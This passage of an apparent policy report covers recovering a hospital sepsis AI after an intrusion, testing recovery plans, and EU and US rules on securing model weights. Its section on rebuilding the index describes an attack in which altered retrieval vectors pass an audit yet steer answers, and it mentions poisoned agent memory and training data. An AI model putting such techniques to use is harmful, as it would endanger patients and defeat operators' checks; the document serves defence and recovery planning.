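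The system and the nurses will never agree completely, so the hospital needs to know how often they disagreed before the attack. If they normally disagree about 10 per cent of patients, the hospital should expect about 20 disagreements among 200 patients. More than about 28 would be unusual enough to stop and investigate. If the system rates a patient as very ill and the nurses do not, a doctor on the trial team should examine the patient and base any treatment on the examination rather than the score.

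### Rebuilding what the system reads and remembers

Retrieval software turns each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, and finds documents whose vectors are close to the question's. An intruder can therefore alter a dosing protocol's vector without changing its text, so that the software gives the model a different document.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested whether an audit could detect altered vectors in an index by recomputing them and allowing small differences. In one test, all the altered vectors passed the audit, yet they put the attacker's document first for a quarter of the targeted questions. In a similar attack, the share of correct answers fell from 75 to 39 per cent. The attacker needs permission to change the index or the files that supply it, which an intruder inside the hospital may have. The safest remedy is to delete the index and recompute every vector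 from verified text, using a verified copy of the software.

An agent's memory is harder to rebuild because there may be no original text to start from. *memorywire* (2026) offers a tool that removes memories from untrusted sources and quarantines any from trusted sources that look like instructions. Staff can preview the changes and reverse deletions, which is useful because a crude filter will also catch harmless notes. The hospital should leave out any memory whose source it can't identify.

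The intrusion can also affect later versions of the model. Suppose the hospital retrains its sepsis model every year on past warnings and nurses' responses. If an intruder suppressed some warnings in March, the next model may learn that those patients were healthy. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter training data. The hospital should mark everything the system logged since 1 February and exclude it from training until someone has checked it. It should also label the suspect scores in patients' records.

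Staff then have to enter the paper records. If the model uses the last 24 hours of vital signs, and nurses measured 200 patients every four hours, staff have 1,200 sets of readings to type before the trial run. At a minute each, this takes five clerks four hours, and they can enter older records later. They must include the time of each measurement, because the model could otherwise treat yesterday's temperature as a new one.

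### Reviewing decisions and telling patients

Restoring the system does not help patients whom it scored incorrectly during the intrusion. A review of past scores should start from the earliest plausible date of entry, because the intruder may have entered weeks before the first confirmed sign. From 1 February to 20 March, the system scored about 9,400 patients, too many to review by hand.

The hospital can run patients' stored data through the verified system and compare the new scores with the old ones. If 1 per cent of the scores differ enough to change a warning, doctors will have 94 cases to review, which would take about 16 hours at 10 minutes each. They should start with patients who should have had a warning but did not, especially those still in hospital or recently sent home.

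This comparison fails if the intruder altered the vital signs, because the verified system would make the same mistake. Doctors should therefore also look at patients who developed sepsis or went to intensive care without a warning, and check their records against laboratory results or the readings stored on the monitors. Pharmacists should review prescriptions based on the altered protocols.

Systems that answer questions or take actions need a wider review. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests using the logs to find out who used the system, what it retrieved, which tools it used and whether it sent data outside. The hospital should also check every blood test the sepsis system ordered, and whether it failed to order any that were needed.

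The hospital should phone any patient who may need treatment as soon as a doctor spots the problem, before the full review is finished. Other affected patients can get a letter explaining what happened, which dates were affected, what the hospital has checked and whom to contact. Bartock and colleagues advise agreeing beforehand on who may share what information, and with whom, since inaccurate statements can do further harm. They also recommend extra staff to answer questions. Nurses and doctors need to know which scores are suspect, and the supplier needs to know if other customers could face the same attack.

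### A recovery that misses its objective

A recovery time objective of four hours may suit a crashed server, but after an intrusion the investigation alone can take longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital has a separate objective of 72 hours for restoring sepsis warnings after an intrusion. If the steps in its recovery plan add up to 68 hours, it has four hours to spare.

| Step | Planned hours | Actual hours | Hours since the halt | Cause of delay |
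|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate enough to begin | 12 | 20 | 20 | Incomplete logs |
| Rebuild identity and network services | 14 | 22 | 42 | Forgotten administrator accounts |
| Restore data and rebuild the index | 10 | 16 | 58 | Earlier restore point, so more edits to redo |
| Install the system and model; check hashes | 4 | 4 | 62 | None |
| Run 300 test cases | 2 | 5 | 67 | Wrong alert threshold; second run needed |
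| Connect patient data; run the trial | 24 | 24 | 91 | None |
| Review the evidence, sign, and turn on warnings | 2 | 2 | 93 | None |

The warnings come back 21 hours late. The hospital could have predicted a delay at hour 20, because the investigation had already used up the four spare hours and four more. NIST's 2010 guide recommends instructions for escalating a problem when a step takes longer than expected. Here, the recovery team should immediately tell the senior nurse, who can arrange staff for a fourth day of manual scoring.

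At hour 67, managers may want to skip the trial so that the hospital can turn on the warnings at hour 69 and meet its objective. The miss rates used in the decision to halt were 30 per 1,000 patients for nurses alone, 20 with a sound system and 80 with a tampered one. At those rates, skipping the trial would prevent two missed cases if the system is sound. If the system has been tampered with and nobody notices for five days, skipping the trial would lead to about 50 more missed cases than manual scoring. Assuming the trial would reveal the tampering, skipping it makes sense only if the chance of tampering is below about 4 per cent.

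A better way to save time is to work in parallel. The order of restoration limits what technicians may connect, but they can prepare later parts on isolated machines with separate logins. If one team had rebuilt the identity service while another restored the data and tested the model, both would have finished by hour 45. Even with all the delays, the trial would have ended at hour 69 and the warnings been back at hour 71. This requires enough technicians for two teams.

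Even a 93-hour recovery would be quick after a large attack. *Exercise a System Recovery Plan*, a US government information sheet, describes an attack on power companies whose control centres were not fully operational for two months, although operators restored power by hand within hours. After ransomware hit the city of Atlanta in March 2018, about a third of the affected software still had problems three months later. The hospital should therefore treat its 72 hours as a target it could miss by weeks.

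### Who signs the return to service

No single person has all the evidence needed to approve a restart. Bartock and colleagues describe security staff checking the restored systems and business owners testing them before they return to service. CoSAI recommends leadership approval at key stages. For the sepsis system, the hospital could require four signatures:

| Who signs | What they confirm | Evidence |
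|---|---|---|
| Head of security | The team has closed the intruder's known routes and found no remaining access | Investigation findings, list of replaced credentials, hash results |
| Technical owner of the system | The restored version is the approved one and works | Reasons for the restore point, test results, list of redone edits |
| Senior nurse | Wards can use it safely | Trial results, confirmation that staff have entered recent paper records |
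| Medical director | The remaining risk is acceptable | The other three statements and a list of unanswered questions |

Anyone who must sign off on restoring the system should be able to refuse. The medical director signs last and should be told clearly what nobody could establish, such as when the intruder first got in. NIST's 2010 guide also includes a check on whether recovery has changed a system so much that it needs a new security assessment, with new hardware as an example. Switching to a different model version should count as such a change too.

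The four signatures allow the system only to issue warnings. The hospital could let it order blood tests again after two weeks without an unexplained error, if the same four people give a new approval. During those weeks, nurses should keep checking 20 unflagged patients by hand each day.

Technicians should make a full backup of the restored system straight away. They should also block the tampered versions from running again by revoking their signatures and removing them from the list of approved software. Otherwise an automatic update could reinstall one, as happened with OpenAI's faulty configuration in July 2026.

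## Testing the plans and meeting legal requirements

The recovery times in a plan are estimates until somebody tests them. The law requires some testing, but mostly it requires documents and reports, so an organisation that wants to know whether its plan works has to test more than the law requires.

### Five tests, from the cheapest to the most demanding

The cheapest test is a discussion exercise, in which the people named in the plan spend two hours talking through an invented attack. Someone who did not write the plan leads it and adds a new fact every 15 minutes, such as that the second approver isn't answering or that the supplier's status page shows no fault. The leader should have people ring the phone numbers and open the documents, since otherwise the exercise tests only what they believe about the plan. The exercise can reveal that two departments are counting on the same spare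 radiologist, or that nobody has the authority to take a particular step, but it cannot show that a backup will load.

That requires a timed restore. Timing starts when a technician who did not make the backup receives clean machines, the stored copy and a list of key holders. It ends when the system passes its test cases, which may be many hours after the server first responds. In the sepsis example, the steps from rebuilding the logins to passing the test cases took 47 hours instead of the planned 30. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the wrong alert threshold before the attack. But it would not have shown that the investigation would take 20 hours, because nobody in a rehearsal has to work out which copy is clean.

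A hospital can test its staff by switching the AI off without warning them. The scan-ranking tool should keep scoring in the background so that a supervising radiologist can step in if a suspected bleed has waited too long. If staff take 25 minutes to notice during the evening rush, about four scans will have arrived unranked. The test also shows whether the automatic fallback starts and whether the night shift can find the printed cards. It reveals little about the third week of an outage, or about an attack that also takes down the phones.

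A hired attack team looks for routes to the weights that the plan doesn't cover. It should try once from outside and once with an ordinary employee's login. If the team reaches the weights, the developer has proof of a weakness, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on how hard the team tried. Five people working for six weeks put in about 7.5 person-months, whereas an OC3 attack by ten professionals over four months takes 40 and an OC4 operation takes 1,200. Hired testers also can't blackmail an engineer. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of protection against OC3 and almost no evidence of protection against OC4.

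The most demanding test for a developer is an attempt to steal dummy weights. The security team makes a file of random numbers the size of a compressed model and stores it under the same controls as the real weights. Testers then try to copy the file to an outside server that the developer owns. They should try several routes, including a portable drive and the backup site. The test should not use the real weights, because that could lead to an actual theft.

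The results give the developer an estimate of *p*, the daily chance of detecting a slow theft. Suppose testers make five attempts at 3.5 gigabytes a day, and the security team catches them on days 3, 9, 4, 12 and 6. That is five detections in 34 days, so

*p* ≈ 5 ÷ 34 ≈ 15 per cent.

In the earlier example, the developer needed this rate to catch 95 per cent of thieves who spent 18 days copying the compressed weights. But with only five attempts, the true rate could be from about 5 to 30 per cent. At 5 per cent, such a thief would go undetected about 40 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁸).

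Only two or three people should know the dates of these tests. Everyone else must treat each alarm as real until one of those people confirms that it is a test, because otherwise a real thief could be mistaken for a tester. The developer learns only about the routes the testers tried.

### Signs of a paper plan

A board member or regulator can learn a lot from a few questions:

| Question | Answer that suggests a paper plan | Answer that deserves some trust |
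|---|---|---|
| When did you last restore the whole system on clean machines? | Never, or only single files | A date in the past year, after the last major change |
| How long did it take, compared with the promised time? | The promised time, with no measurement | "47 hours against 30, so we changed the plan" |
| How long after a night-time alarm did outbound traffic stop? | An estimate | A measured time, shorter than a thief would need to copy the compressed model |
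| How many unlisted copies of the weights did the last search find? | Nobody has searched | A number, and the date someone dealt with them |
| When did the key holders last rebuild the backup key? | When they received their shares | A date in the past year |
| How many people on each shift have practised without the AI? | Everyone received the slides | A figure that includes nights and weekends |
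| Which faults from the last test are still open? | The test found none | A list with owners and deadlines |

Someone independent of the team should choose which system to restore and which night to raise a test alarm, because a team that sets its own test may choose an easy one. If a team passes every test, the tests are usually too easy.

### Duties on developers

The most detailed rules on weights are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The code is optional, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's security chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

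Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that closely match RAND's OC3, so the code's minimum goal is close to SL3's. The developer must keep a register of every place that stores weights, encrypt the weights, and review at least every six months which people and software have access. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

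If a serious breach involves the theft of weights, the developer must report it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five days of learning that its model was involved or was reasonably likely to have been. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version did not "prescribe any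 particular standards" for these plans.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have similar requirements on weights. The Illinois duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duty on weights | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
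| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to meet duties the Commission can already enforce | Set a security goal and adopt listed measures or equivalents | 5 days for theft of weights |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
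| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework and undergo yearly audits | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases |

The state deadlines may not apply to the theft of weights. Suppose an intelligence agency copies a model in March, the developer finds out on 10 April, and nobody has been hurt. The EU code requires a first report by 15 April. The developer does not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 treats theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

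The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, an earlier version of the Illinois law, contain the same condition.

New York first passed a broader rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report, if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought the law closer to California's.

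Under a narrower definition, officials don't have to read about every mistaken file permission. But they lose the report that would be most useful after a theft, one made before anyone uses the stolen model. Investigators may also never be able to prove that the stolen copy caused a particular death.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and that its pay cannot depend on the result. Such an auditor may lack expertise in physical security and cybersecurity, so a developer should choose a firm that also has these skills. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate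 Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies of this size.

A developer can write one framework for several of these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages derive from the EU code and which from SB 53. In an earlier version, the developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. METR warns that the document may not comply fully with either set of rules, so a developer should not simply copy it.

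### Duties on organisations that use AI

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. They must withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, including by poisoning their training data. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make them robust. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must meet these requirements. A hospital that builds its own tool may count as a provider. If it buys the tool instead, it has separate duties under Article 26, including suspending the tool if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health or safety.

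These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as prioritising emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in 2026 could therefore wait almost two years for Article 15 to apply to the tool.

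In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, already requires hospitals to have a contingency plan for electronic health data. The plan must cover backups, disaster recovery and how to keep critical processes going in an emergency. Testing the plan is "addressable", which means a hospital that documents why testing would not be reasonable can use an alternative or skip it. The rule sets no time limit for restoring anything.

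In January 2025 the US health department proposed that hospitals have written procedures for restoring certain critical systems and data within 72 hours, and that they test their plans every year. Suppliers that handle patient data would have to tell a hospital within 24 hours of activating their own contingency plans. Health industry groups asked the government to withdraw the proposal. The 72-hour limit is a reasonable planning target, but it is not legally binding unless the department adopts it in a final rule, so a hospital should check whether that has happened before treating it as a legal deadline.

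European banks and insurers face much stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and have a way to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Larger firms selected by regulators must also have skilled testers attack their live systems at least every three years. A bank must send a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These rules cover an AI tool if the bank relies on it for a critical function.

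### Would compliance show that a plan works?

The rules for developers are mainly about preventing theft and tampering, and do little to make developers keep a model available to the people who depend on it. The EU code requires a team that can respond to breaches and recover from them, but its list of security measures includes neither backups of weights nor a standby service. The rules for organisations that deploy models cover backups and recovery, but not whether a substitute model has the right alert threshold or whether nurses can still do the work by hand.

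Under the code and the California and New York laws, developers report incidents to government bodies, not to customers. A hospital could therefore meet all its own duties and still not know that someone had altered the model it uses, unless its contract requires the supplier to tell it.

Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes in other industries work less well if they lack a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, or enforcement. California can punish a developer for breaking its promises, but its law lets the developer decide what to promise. Illinois adds verification by an auditor, but the auditor may have no reason to look for a restore test if the developer's framework doesn't promise one.

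Of the rules for developers, the EU code comes closest to requiring them to test their plans. It calls for frequent test attacks and regular outside security reviews, but only "as appropriate", and the outside reviews are meant for developers whose own expertise is inadequate. A developer could also pass every test attack without knowing how long it would take to restore its service.

Of these regimes, only DORA would routinely lead an organisation to produce good evidence that its recovery plan works. Even so, a bank could test its servers thoroughly and never check whether its staff can make decisions without the AI. A hospital could voluntarily adopt DORA's yearly tests and add an unannounced switch-off of its AI.

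### Publishing the evidence or keeping it confidential

A breach harms customers and the public as well as the developer, yet they mostly have to rely on the developer's own claims about its security. Published test results would let a hospital compare suppliers and make it harder for a developer to describe weak protection as "multiple layers". They would also help governments judge whether voluntary measures are enough.

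Publishing a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, especially if the developer needs a year to fix them. Staff may also search less thoroughly for problems if they expect the press to report them. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to Congress, called for clear guidance on when information that companies voluntarily give the government could become public. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already share information about threats privately.

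The laws mostly let developers publish less than they report or keep on file. Under the EU code, developers give the AI Office a full report on each model, except for anything national security law requires them to remove, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. California lets developers redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers must publish a "high-level summary" of each audit within 30 days and give officials the full report on request.

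A summary is useful only if it contains results. Developers could safely publish the date and scope of each test, the level of attacker it simulated, who carried it out, and how many serious faults remained unfixed after 90 days. They should keep the routes the testers used and any unfixed flaws confidential. They should also be careful about publishing some measured times. "We stopped the test theft in 40 minutes" reveals little, but adding that it took four hours on a Sunday would show a thief when the response is slower. Regulators should see both figures.

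### Outside checks since 2025

Independent checks of developers' security are still rare, and outsiders see little of the results. The December assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic reached the public through unnamed sources, and METR and Redwood Research examined only one week of a single incident. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

Ordinary security certificates add little assurance. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards behind them lack even a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, so two auditors could examine different things and both pass the same developer.

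In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Such evaluators can see whether staff follow the rules day to day, which a yearly audit might miss. However, people who are good at evaluating models may have no experience of breaking into data centres. The commitment will improve knowledge of weight security only if the companies bring in people with that experience and let them attack the systems.

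On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press (2026), it covers internal controls and an external auditor (see also Forbes, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could meet its broad terms by confirming that the controls exist on paper. The companies could make the audits much more informative by having the auditor choose the date of a dummy-weights test, watch it, and publicly report whether the security team caught the testers.
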